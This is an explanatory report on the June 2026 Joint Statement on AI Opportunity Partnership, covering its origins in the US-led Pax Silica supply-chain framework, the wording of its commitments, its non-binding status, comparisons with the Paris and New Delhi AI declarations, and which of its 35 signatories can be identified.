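# The June 2026 US AI Opportunity Statement and its 35 signatories

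## Where the statement came from

Thirty-five governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement, officially titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in Washington in June 2026. In the one-page text, they support pro-growth regulation of AI and joint work on the chips, energy and minerals it needs. The US State Department led the effort as part of Pax Silica, a framework it launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains.

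The statement sets out political intentions and is not legally binding. American diplomats sometimes write this status into the text itself. In the U.S. Department of State's *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026), a January agreement on AI research, the two governments wrote that it expressed their intent, created no legal rights or obligations, and did not commit either side to spend money.

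### The physical supply chain behind AI

Training and running an AI model both require an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips in data centres. This processing power is usually called compute. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs and the architect of Pax Silica, said "There is no AI without compute" in a speech in Jerusalem, *Signing of the U.S.-Israel Joint Statement (Pax Silica Framework)* (2026).

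Compute in turn depends on many other industries. Chip factories need refined minerals and specialised machinery. Jeffrey Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, points out in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that data centres need electricity and water, and that their customers reach them through undersea cables, fibre and satellites. The AI stack is the field's term for the layers that make up an AI service, from energy and chips through data centres and networks to models and applications. In CSIS's *Fireside Discussion with Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (2026), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, Helberg listed the layers as energy, minerals, components, machinery, manufacturing, data centres, models and apps. A shortage low in the stack slows everything above it. Without the right refined metal, factories make fewer chips,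 which leaves less compute for training and running models.

Washington's worry about China starts near the bottom of the supply chain, with critical minerals, which chips, batteries and power equipment require and only a few countries supply. China does between 60% and over 90% of the world's processing of these minerals, depending on the mineral and the stage, according to Benzinga's *US, Allies Move To Strengthen AI Supply Chains* (2026). At the CSIS event, Helberg gave a higher figure, saying one country had 90% to 100% of refined minerals, over half of the older types of chip and 85% of smartphones. Benzinga's range is the safer guide, since Helberg's figure fits only the minerals whose refining is most concentrated. On either figure, a manufacturer outside China would struggle to replace Chinese refining quickly.

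A government can turn such a position into pressure through export controls, which are limits on selling sensitive goods or technology abroad. China did so in 2025 with rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and other products. At the same CSIS event, the moderator, Gracelin Baskaran, recalled how fast American car production had stopped. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, said carmakers had had roughly two weeks. In *Pax Silica*, the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs traces the whole initiative to this episode. It says Beijing used a near-monopoly to extract compromises on tariffs, and Washington wanted to prevent a repeat.

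In written testimony to the senators considering his nomination, Helberg (2025) had already said that decades of globalisation had left the US economy reliant on technology suppliers within reach of its adversaries. He promised to make a secure supply chain the State Department's overarching framework.

The United States also uses export controls, chiefly on advanced chips, but its policy has wavered. The week Pax Silica launched, the government said it would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its advanced H200 processor to China. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* lists this decision among the early signs of trouble because it didn't match the stakes officials described at the launch. The United States can buy fewer minerals from China while selling it more chips, but the decision made it harder to tell partners to guard sensitive technology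 closely.

### Pax Silica from December 2025 to June 2026

Seven countries signed the founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration, on 12 December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Canada, Taiwan and the European Union attended as guests. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, attended but chose not to sign, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The same analysis says the initiative was new in combining energy, minerals, chips and networks, which earlier American diplomacy had handled separately.

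Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed in the spring. The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined on 23 June, two days before the second summit, according to Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026). Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were among those that signed during the summit.

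The group's makeup changed as it grew. In January, at a public event transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), Helberg described it as a club of advanced manufacturers with roughly 76% of the world's capacity to make semiconductors. In February he reasoned that manufacturers are the customers for minerals, so a coalition of manufacturing countries could commit to buying the output of new mines. By the end of June the members also included Panama, which has a shipping canal, and Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan, which have minerals to sell.

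Helberg denied that any of this was a strategy against China. He told the Hudson audience that it was "an America strategy", meant to give American companies reliable factories, mines and shipping at a competitive price. Some of his examples alluded to China, however. He wanted to be sure that he would not wake up to find a foreign military in control of a partner's biggest port, and he complained of a country that habitually floods commodity markets to drive out new competitors. When Baskaran asked in February whether participating countries would be pressed to choose between the United States and China, he replied mildly that many countries have a relationship with China and that he hoped for a reasonable understanding with them on how to secure the supply chain together.

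In the Hudson speech, Helberg listed four policy aims for Pax Silica: protecting critical infrastructure, protecting sensitive technologies, acting against dumping and promoting what he called a pro-innovation agenda on AI. The last of these led directly to the AI Opportunity Statement. The first three could require a good deal of a partner, such as screening foreign investors or restricting sales. The AI agenda required much less, at least on paper, which may be why more governments were ready to sign a text about it than to join Pax Silica.

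### The summit of 25–26 June 2026

The State Department hosted the second Pax Silica Summit at the US Institute of Peace in Washington, and Helberg chaired it. He had joined the department in October 2025 after working at Google, advising the head of the data company Palantir, serving on a congressional commission on China and writing a book about technology and the struggle for global power.

Officials from at least two dozen countries attended, along with technology companies and investors, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). India sent its information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took part for the United States. The Emirati delegation brought companies including the AI group G42 and the investment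 firm MGX. Alongside the event, the United States, Israel and the Emirates held what Helberg called their first trilateral economic dialogue. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) that private companies joined some of the sessions.

Helberg opened the meeting on Thursday 25 June. He announced the AI Opportunity Statement and several projects, including a cargo platform for Panama (Pax Pass) and a training programme with Stanford University (Foundry School). Christopher Landau, the Deputy Secretary of State, spoke later and welcomed the new members of Pax Silica.

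The governments signed the statement that same Thursday, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). Some signed through their embassies, with Bahrain represented by its ambassador and Estonia by its deputy head of mission. Landau spoke that day of more than 20 countries behind the AI initiative, while Helberg said 35. Helberg's figure is correct; Japan's foreign ministry also gave it a few days later. The State Department published the text and the list of signatories on 26 June, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported.

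### The American case

Helberg's speech centered on the argument that governments should see AI as an opportunity. They "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," he said, as reported in IANS (2026), *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*. The reasoning is roughly as follows. Innovation and investment are the surest way to broad prosperity, and AI is now the main field for both. AI requires an enormous amount of building, from power plants to chip factories, and the private companies that do it go where governments make it easy. A government that starts from restriction therefore misses out on the gains. Helberg wrote more bluntly on X that the future of AI will belong to whoever builds first and builds the most capacity, and that being first to regulate will not decide it.

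The argument is about priorities, and the word "primarily" allows for some rules, with little indication of which ones. When asked about the dangers of AI, Helberg said his government viewed them practically, as threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security. This narrow list omits most of what AI laws elsewhere deal with, such as discrimination and privacy. A government that cares about those could accept everything Helberg said about investment and still want to regulate.

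Washington was also restricting AI itself that month. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reported that the Commerce Department had just forced the American developer Anthropic to disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. A State Department representative said the country could pursue technological dominance and protect critical technologies at once. Helberg defended the careful release of the most advanced models as a way to keep friends and partners safe from attack. So the opportunity he described was freedom for companies from heavy regulation, without a promise that foreigners would get the best American models.

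Landau based his case for cooperation on the supply chain. "No single nation holds every link in these technologies' supply chains," he said, and he saw this as a strength because free-market countries could combine their capabilities in a way that no command economy could match alone. His claim about supply chains is easy to support. Helberg had pointed out at CSIS that Singapore makes about a tenth of the world's semiconductors, South Korea has Samsung and SK Hynix, and Japan has an advanced robotics industry. Bean likewise argues that the United States, despite its "America First" politics, cannot build the whole chain by itself.

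The second half is harder to establish. A coalition with three quarters of chip-making capacity may still have to stop production because it lacks a metal that China refines, as the carmakers found in 2025. The Hungarian Institute's test, that the allies would have to dominate every phase of production, seems too strict, since a second supplier of reasonable size already weakens a threat to cut off the first. Still, in June 2026 the members had mostly just announced plans for new refining and manufacturing, so Landau's claim described what they might do together more than what they had done.

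Another suspicion was that "cooperation" meant buying American technology. It had some basis, since Helberg had told the Hudson audience in January that winning the AI race included making American-led systems the global default. In the week of the summit he answered it by pointing to Israel and the Emirates, which had used American technology to build their own technology sectors that, in his words, "punch far above their weight". Both are rich countries with close ties to Washington, so their success is limited evidence of what a poorer signatory could expect.

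### Names, signatories and members

The statement goes by several names. Japan's foreign ministry uses the official title, Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Deccan Chronicle and Benzinga shorten this to Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, and AI Opportunity Statement is a still shorter form. Helberg called it the Declaration on AI Opportunity. The most confusing name is "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", which Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used in *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) when it announced that the country had signed. This name is easily mistaken for the Pax Silica Declaration, a separate text that governments sign to join the framework. Estonia did not sign that text in June, and became an observer in Pax Silica instead.

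Signatories are governments that signed the AI Opportunity Statement, and members are governments that signed the Pax Silica Declaration. After the summit, Helberg gave the totals as 24 members and 35 signatories, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Press reports often confuse the two. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gives 35 as the membership of Pax Silica, although it also notes that Bahrain signed the statement without having joined the alliance. Qatar and the Emirates were both signatories and members.

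## What the statement promises and how it differs from the Pax Silica Declaration

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is about 370 words long and has a preamble, three priorities and a short closing paragraph. In the preamble, the governments "affirm a shared vision for our innovation ecosystems" and commit to the principles of trusted partnership and technological progress. They also agree that AI depends on minerals, energy, compute and chip-making, and that it should develop through collaboration and fair competition.

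A government can keep these promises without taking any particular action, as long as it continues to hold the same views. The word "commitment" occurs only here, and it refers to principles. "Trusted" occurs six times, but the governments never define it. The closest definition is in the *Pax Silica Declaration*, whose members want ties with "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices". American officials would be unlikely to describe a Chinese state-backed supplier that way, but each signatory of the statement can decide for itself whom it trusts.

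### Rules for AI

Under the first priority, the governments support policies that advance innovation and promote investment. They also "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which startups, workers, citizens and others can test, use and expand AI.

The statement doesn't name any laws to repeal or kinds of rules to avoid, so each government can decide how much to do. It could repeal AI rules that deter investors, or open a regulatory sandbox, where companies test a product under a regulator's supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. It could also do nothing new and still keep the promise, since almost every country already has some policy that promotes investment, such as a tax credit for research.

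"Pro-growth" doesn't rule out strict AI laws, because governments disagree about which rules help growth. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, defended further regulation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A government that agrees with Macron could sign the statement and then pass a strict AI law. Estonia signed after the European Union had already passed its AI law.

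The signatories never mention strict regulation, so MLex went too far in summarising the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was closer when it wrote that the governments had affirmed a "shared understanding" on innovation and cooperation. Washington had obtained firmer wording from India in February. Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation* reports Helberg's summary that both countries "pledge to adopt" pro-growth rules. The June statement probably used a weaker verb so that all 35 governments would sign.

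### Energy, minerals, chips and exports

The second priority is cooperation on supply chains. The governments plan joint research and development to expand energy infrastructure, produce critical minerals, use skilled workers and speed up the growth of "trusted semiconductor ecosystems".

The promise of research and development is modest. Two governments could keep it on energy by funding a shared programme on grid equipment or reactor design, without building a power station. On minerals, they could work on new refining methods, which would at least address the stage where China's position is strongest, but a new mine or refinery also needs permits, loans and a customer. The statement does not mention offtake agreements, contracts in which a buyer commits to a mine's future output, which Bean lists among the concrete steps that Pax Silica still lacked after the summit. On skills, a government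 would have to train people or help them move between countries, and on chips it might share a laboratory or a pilot production line.

The governments "will also explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries, including trusted connectivity, which presumably means cables and network equipment from approved suppliers. This would mean selling several layers of the stack abroad as a package. Trade ministries would have to work together to look for buyers and perhaps arrange loans.

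The word "our" fits some signatories better than others. South Korea and Japan make important parts of the stack and could actually export it jointly with the United States, but most countries make little of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as apparently "the front-end of the effort to promote the American technology stack". American officials had openly promoted AI exports at the New Delhi summit in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The statement does not define "partner countries", so a small signatory could end up as a customer.

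### Investment, data centres and models

The third priority, on private industry, is the longest. The governments first seek to foster developer tools and platforms that make it easier for new companies to start. A government could do this by funding free software tools or by stopping a dominant platform from shutting out rivals, although the American companies that own most of the platforms would probably oppose the second.

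Next, they "endeavor to facilitate cross-border venture capital flows" and research partnerships. Venture capital is money invested in young companies in exchange for a share of them. To help it across borders, a government might simplify its approval of foreign investors or let its pension funds invest in startups abroad. Members of Pax Silica have also said they want tighter security checks on investment. A government could pursue both aims by making investment easier for investors from friendly countries and harder for others, but the signatories don't say so explicitly.

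Finally, the signatories intend to work together on data centres, access to compute, AI models and applications. A government could support data centres by providing land, permits and a quick grid connection, and could widen access to compute by buying processing time for universities and small companies. The United States could do more than anyone else, because it decides which countries may buy the most advanced American chips.

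The promise on models covers both open and closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open model because its developer publishes the weights (the numbers set during training), while the developer of a closed model keeps them private and sells access. The governments name both kinds and so avoid taking sides in a long dispute over which is better for business and security, but they ask for both to be "trusted".

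### How much the verbs require

Critics might accuse a signatory of breaking its word if it has no new data centre under construction a year after signing. Whether they are right depends on the verb in the statement.

If a government had promised to "support" new data centres, it could cite a minister's approving speech as support. "Aim to" would require only that it have the goal, which it could miss in good faith. "Plan to" is slightly stronger because critics could ask to see the plan, though governments often revise plans. "Will explore" sounds the firmest, and it is the only "will" in the statement, but one meeting would satisfy it, even if the officials concluded that data centres were a bad idea. "Seek to" and "endeavor to" require some effort, so a government that did nothing would break its promise, but one that made a token effort could probably defend itself. "Intend to" describes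 the government's intention on the day it signed, so critics would have to show that it never had that intention.

In the US AI Opportunity Statement, the governments say they "intend to work together to enable" industry partnerships and investment in data centres. They don't use "shall", the word treaties normally use for duties, and they don't specify a number of data centres or a deadline. This makes the commitment harder to check than a promise that each government would open one data centre by June 2027. Even if a government does everything it says it intends to do, companies may still decide not to invest.

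Outsiders could check a few of the promises, at least in part. They could find out whether officials met to discuss joint exports and whether any joint research programmes exist, though a single programme between two of the 35 governments might satisfy the text. Statistics exist on venture capital and computing capacity, but the governments set no target or starting point, and both figures could rise during an AI boom whatever governments do. The promise on regulation is the hardest to check. A signatory that banned most uses of AI would plainly have broken it, but almost any less restrictive law has supporters who say it's good for growth.

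### What the statement leaves out

The governments promise no money and set no deadlines. They create no secretariat, or permanent office, to organise their work, and they schedule no review, so nobody is responsible for asking signatories such as Estonia or Bahrain what they have done since June. There is also no procedure for leaving, but a government can simply stop acting on the text.

The statement also omits export controls, so a signatory could sell chip-making equipment to China without contradicting it. The text does not mention China or stop signatories from also joining a Chinese-led initiative. These omissions made the statement easier to sign for countries that trade heavily with China, but left Washington with little to cite if one of them later moved closer to Beijing.

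The statement does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "privacy". Its closest reference to these subjects is the phrase "secure and trusted AI ecosystems". The omission fits Helberg's argument at the summit that governments should not start from restriction, although a text about investment need not cover everything, and signatories may deal with safety elsewhere. The closing paragraph lists entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law as the governments' shared values, but not democracy or human rights, which would have been awkward for the Gulf monarchies that signed.

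### The Pax Silica Declaration

The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers the whole supply chain. Members encourage partnerships on every layer of the AI stack and on transport. The text mentions semiconductors only once. Press reports often call it a semiconductor agreement, but the Carnegie Endowment argues that it was always about AI more than chips.

The Declaration goes further than the statement mainly on trade and security. Its members want to protect private investment from "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices". Overcapacity means a country has more factories than its customers need, and dumping means it sells the surplus abroad at unfairly low prices. American officials regularly accuse China of both, but the Declaration does not name it. The members also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" and to strengthen investment security. A member could do this by imposing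 tariffs on dumped minerals at the same time as its partners, or by screening foreign investors and blocking those who might gain control of a port or a chip company.

On sensitive technology, members "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". The subject is tougher than anything in the statement, but the verb is weaker, since a government can understand the importance of something without acting on it. "Respective" means that each member keeps its own rules and doesn't have to copy the American list of banned exports. The United States and nine other members returned to this subject in the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, which provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

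In return, members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment calls this a reversal of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to many countries and which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. It adds that the offer had no licensing requirements attached yet. This meant that no partner could know in advance what it would be able to buy.

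The European Commission signed for the European Union. It based its expectation of access to chips on a separate EU–US statement of August 2025, not on this sentence, and planned to ask Washington to confirm that no export restrictions would apply, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*.

| | AI Opportunity Statement | Pax Silica Declaration |
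|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI policy, with cooperation on the supply chains behind it | The whole AI supply chain, from minerals to models |
| AI regulation | Signatories support pro-innovation policies and aim for pro-growth rules | Nothing |
| Investment screening | Nothing; signatories endeavour to ease venture capital flows | Members intend to strengthen investment security |
| Sensitive technology | Nothing | Members understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their own rules |
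| Unfair trade | A mention of fair competition | Members intend to act on non-market practices, as appropriate |
| Access to technology | Signatories intend to expand access to compute | Members will endeavour to give trusted partners the full stack |
| Legal force | Non-binding | Non-binding |
| What joining gives | A public show of support, with no projects reserved for signatories | A place in Pax Silica and a chance to take part in its projects |
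| Governments, end of June 2026 | 35 | 24 |

The offers at the June summit show most clearly how the benefits of joining differ. Helberg described Pax Silica as "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). He addressed its projects to "Pax partners" and "Pax Silica economies". Jewish Insider reported that Stanford, for instance, would develop a curriculum that institutions across those economies could adopt. Stanciuc writes in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) that Pax Silica gives members access to shared investment opportunities and pushes them towards joint projects and coordinated export controls, whereas signing the AI Opportunity Statement means agreeing symbolically on a common purpose.

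Pax Silica projects aren't strictly limited to members, though. Bean points out that the second phase of the Pax Pass cargo project covers some economies that had not joined, such as Indonesia. He also found few tangible outcomes by the summer, apart from the AI statement and a handful of early projects. A new member in June therefore joined mainly for what Pax Silica might offer later.

### What "non-binding" means

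A treaty creates duties under international law, and a government that breaches them gives the other parties a legal claim against it. Whether a text is legally binding depends largely on what the governments intended. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) likewise required the parties to intend a legal obligation, so a document meant to have only political or moral weight did not count as an international agreement.

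Three weeks before the summit, Fife (2026) presented a similar draft definition to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. The draft defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law.

Neither the AI Opportunity Statement nor the Pax Silica Declaration mentions its legal status. The U.S. Department of State was more careful in its January text with Israel, which says that it is not binding, that the two governments will cooperate within their existing laws, and that any change of law will go through the normal domestic procedures. Leaving out such a clause did not make the June statement binding. Its verbs express hopes and intentions, and it lacks the provisions on ratification, entry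 into force and disputes that treaties commonly contain. The US government assured the European Commission that the Declaration was not legally binding and carried no financial obligations, according to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica no new date for green light from EU27*.

A non-binding text can still have effects. Fife explained that the drafters chose the words "as such" because these agreements might have other important consequences. Some members of the commission noted, for example, that a non-binding agreement can help show how governments interpret a treaty they have already signed. It can also have binding effects under a country's own law. A text as general as the AI Opportunity Statement is more likely to have political consequences than legal ones. An American diplomat who dislikes a signatory's new AI law can cite the statement's first priority, and the signatory would have to explain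 why its law is good for growth.

In Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026), Marco Perugini argues that the Pax Silica Declaration will constrain the European Union in practice, citing a proposed $250 million minerals fund, a secretariat function and the Foundry School training programme. In Perugini's account, governments that pay into the fund will find it hard to stop, European trainees will learn American standards, and countries outside the group may seem less reliable to those who allocate scarce chips. The argument about money is the weakest because Washington has assured members that they owe nothing. The argument about reputation is more plausible because it needs no new institution. Perugini's overall argument would apply less to the AI Opportunity Statement, which has no fund or training programme.

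### Why governments sign such texts

One reason is speed. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a binding agreement on subjects such as chips would have needed the European Parliament's consent. The member states' ambassadors classified the Declaration as non-binding, so the Commission could sign without a parliamentary vote. Verfassungsblog accepts that this was legally correct but argues that it was undemocratic, because the parliament held no debate and the Commission published no impact assessment.

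A non-binding text also saves American officials time, since a formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. For some non-binding texts, the law requires only that the Secretary of State send them to Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* explains. According to *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, these are texts that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy or that the heads of the foreign affairs committees request in writing. The Declaration would seem to meet the first criterion if it matters as much as Helberg says. It is less clear whether the AI Opportunity Statement does.

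Vague wording also lets governments with different laws sign the same document. Agence Europe reported that the Commission joined Pax Silica on the understanding that the EU's export controls, investment screening and freedom to regulate would not change. The most demanding parts of the Declaration concern those same policies, but the Commission could accept the aims and still make every decision itself.

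Signing may also bring rewards. The European Commission said in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it expected new opportunities for European business. A smaller country may hope for investment, or may not want to explain to Washington why it refused a text that requires so little. The United States could show within a day that 35 governments had endorsed its general approach to AI. But the endorsement was thin, because governments that had rewritten their laws appeared on the same list as those that had only sent an ambassador to sign.

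### Paris and New Delhi

Governments had signed non-binding texts on AI at earlier international summits. The closest comparisons are the texts signed in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) calls for AI to be safe, ethical, sustainable and based on human rights. It supports more international cooperation on governing AI, including through the United Nations. It also discusses avoiding market concentration, which the AI Opportunity Statement does not mention. Some of its announcements are concrete enough to check, unlike most promises in the AI Opportunity Statement. Nine countries, including France, India and Kenya, had launched a platform for public-interest AI, and participants backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

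China signed in Paris, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories and stresses that the two refusals had different causes. The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance also urged governments to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, according to the BBC. The first priority of the AI Opportunity Statement, issued sixteen months later, also uses the term "pro-growth".

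The Paris statement includes a short passage on trust and safety and praise for the earlier summits on the subject, though it gives safety far less room than the British hosts did in 2023. CSIS therefore overstates the change when it suggests that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official Paris documents.

A year later the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names, including the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, with sections on affordable access, skills, science and energy efficiency. Where it mentions a voluntary charter or platform, the wording is often just "take note of", a diplomatic phrase that stops short of approval. It calls for secure AI, industry-led voluntary measures and respect for national sovereignty,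 and it never uses the word "governance".

That last omission probably helped Washington to agree. At the same summit, Kratsios said that the United States rejected global governance of AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026). The published English text has "secure" where the headline has "safe". Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, welcomed the declaration. He told the news agency AFP that the commitments might not be very substantial, but the most important thing was that governments were making them at all.

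The Washington text is narrower than the Paris and New Delhi texts. It covers investment and supply chains among trusted partners, while the other two cover access to AI for developing countries. The three are still compatible. India, Japan, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates signed or endorsed all of them, so signing the Washington text does not show that a government had given up the aims it supported in Paris.

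## Which countries and regions signed

Official announcements and press reports name seven of the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement: Bahrain, Estonia, India, Japan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. MLex reported that the State Department published the full list on 26 June, and that list is the authority for the other 28 names. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* opens with "We, the undersigned", but the copy Japan released has no names underneath.

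### Confirmed signatures

| Region | Confirmed signatories of the statement | Pax Silica members at the end of June 2026 whose signature on the statement is unconfirmed | Joined Pax Silica by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | United States (member) | None | None |
| Latin America | None | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama | None |
| Europe | Estonia (observer) | European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom | Italy (signature on the statement unconfirmed) |
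| Middle East | Bahrain (not a member), Qatar (member), United Arab Emirates (member) | Israel | None |
| South and Central Asia | India (member) | Kazakhstan | None |
| East Asia and the Pacific | Japan (member) | Australia, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | None |

The evidence for the seven varies in quality. Estonia's foreign ministry announced its own signature, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted Japan among the 35. Deccan Chronicle carried a report from the news agency PTI that India had signed. Middle East AI News named the three Gulf states. The evidence for the United States is slightly weaker.

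Most of the 19 members in the third column probably signed too. The statement requires less of governments than the Pax Silica Declaration does, and many members had officials at the summit. But governments had to sign each text separately, and some might have joined Pax Silica for the minerals or the investment but not wanted to sign a text on AI regulation.

The evidence does not settle whether South Korea signed. Its vice foreign minister, Kim Jina, attended the summit and reaffirmed Seoul's commitment to an innovation-friendly business environment, which is very close to the statement's first priority, according to IANS's *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The same article names the United States and India as backers of the statement, but it does not say that South Korea signed.

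### The United States, the European Union and Taiwan

The United States is almost certainly one of the 35. IANS wrote that India had joined "the United States and 34 other countries" in backing the text, which literally means 36 governments. The reporter most likely counted India twice, since the United States and 34 others, including India, make 35. The reporter may instead have left the United States out of the 35 because it was the host.

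Earlier US practice supports the first reading. The United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration alongside its partners in December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, lists it as one of the seven founding signatories. It would be odd for the State Department to organise a second text for "the undersigned" and not sign it. If the United States is one of the 35, the American letter that Stanciuc describes as going to 35 countries could have gone to only 34 others.

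It is unclear whether the European Union signed the AI statement. The European Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU, but that is a different document. Estonia signed the AI statement, but this does not show whether the EU did. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed the Declaration in their own names in the same week as the EU, so a member state's signature neither replaces an EU signature nor rules one out.

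The wording in different sources does little to show whether the EU is one of the 35. The UAE Embassy in Washington wrote of "thirty-five nations", which seems to exclude the EU, but diplomats use such words loosely. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* lists the EU among "member countries", between Israel and South Korea.

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs referred to "35 countries and regions", and Bean referred to 35 "economies". Either term could cover the EU, and both are commonly used to include Taiwan, which neither Japan nor the United States recognises as a state. If the ministry chose its words carefully, at least one signatory was not a recognised country. But Japanese officials use "countries and regions" so routinely that the phrase is weak evidence that any particular entity signed.

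Taiwan probably did not sign. Its deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, attended the summit, and Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) describes Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant" in Pax Silica. That label refers to the Pax Silica Declaration, though, and the article says only that "participating governments" were expected to sign the AI statement. *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026), a Chinese-language report published after the summit by CNA, the Taiwanese news agency behind Focus Taiwan, leads with Taiwan's attendance as a non-signatory. It reports that more than 30 countries had signed the AI statement, without saying Taiwan was one of them.

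Taiwan's government would have had good reason to publicise a signature. It rarely gets to sign a text alongside dozens of other governments, and its foreign ministry said after the summit that it hoped such cooperation would widen Taiwan's international space, according to CNA's *台灣出席矽盛世峰會 外交部：強化高科技供應鏈合作* (2026).

Washington had already found another way to include Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. hold sixth Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* (2026) reported that Taiwanese and American officials signed a separate pact on 27 January agreeing to the principles of Pax Silica. Helberg led the American side, and Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin represented Taiwan. Hou travelled to Washington to witness the signing, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The two-party document let Taiwan endorse the principles and spared other governments the diplomatic trouble of signing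 beside it.

### How 24 members and 35 signatories fit together

Helberg's totals from the summit were 24 members of Pax Silica and 35 signatories of the statement. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) also reported these totals.

Pax Silica had 14 members by early May, and four more, including the EU, joined on 23 June. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama then joined, bringing the total to 24. The members at that point were 23 countries and one regional body, the EU.

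If all 24 members signed the AI Opportunity Statement, then 11 governments signed only the statement:

35 signatories − 24 members = 11 signatories outside Pax Silica

Pax Silica had only 24 members, so at least 11 of the 35 signatories were outside it. Each member that declined to sign would raise that number by one. Bahrain and Estonia are two of these governments, and the other nine or more can be identified only from the official list.

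So about a third or more of the signatories had endorsed the American approach to AI without joining the American supply-chain group. Some may have been on their way to joining, and Helberg told IANS that he would "continue to expand this coalition". Others may not have wanted to commit to more than the statement.

Reports of how many members joined during the summit week differ by one. Landau spoke of nine new signatories on the first day, and Jewish Insider also named nine. IANS later listed ten, including El Salvador, which presumably signed or confirmed after the officials had written their speeches. Ten is the right number for the whole week, because 14 earlier members and ten new ones make 24.

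Jewish Insider also gave a total of 22, although the 14 and nine in its own list make 23, possibly because somebody counted countries and left out the EU. Brussels Report (2026) already had the correct total of 24 on 25 June, although it named only five of the six governments that were about to join.

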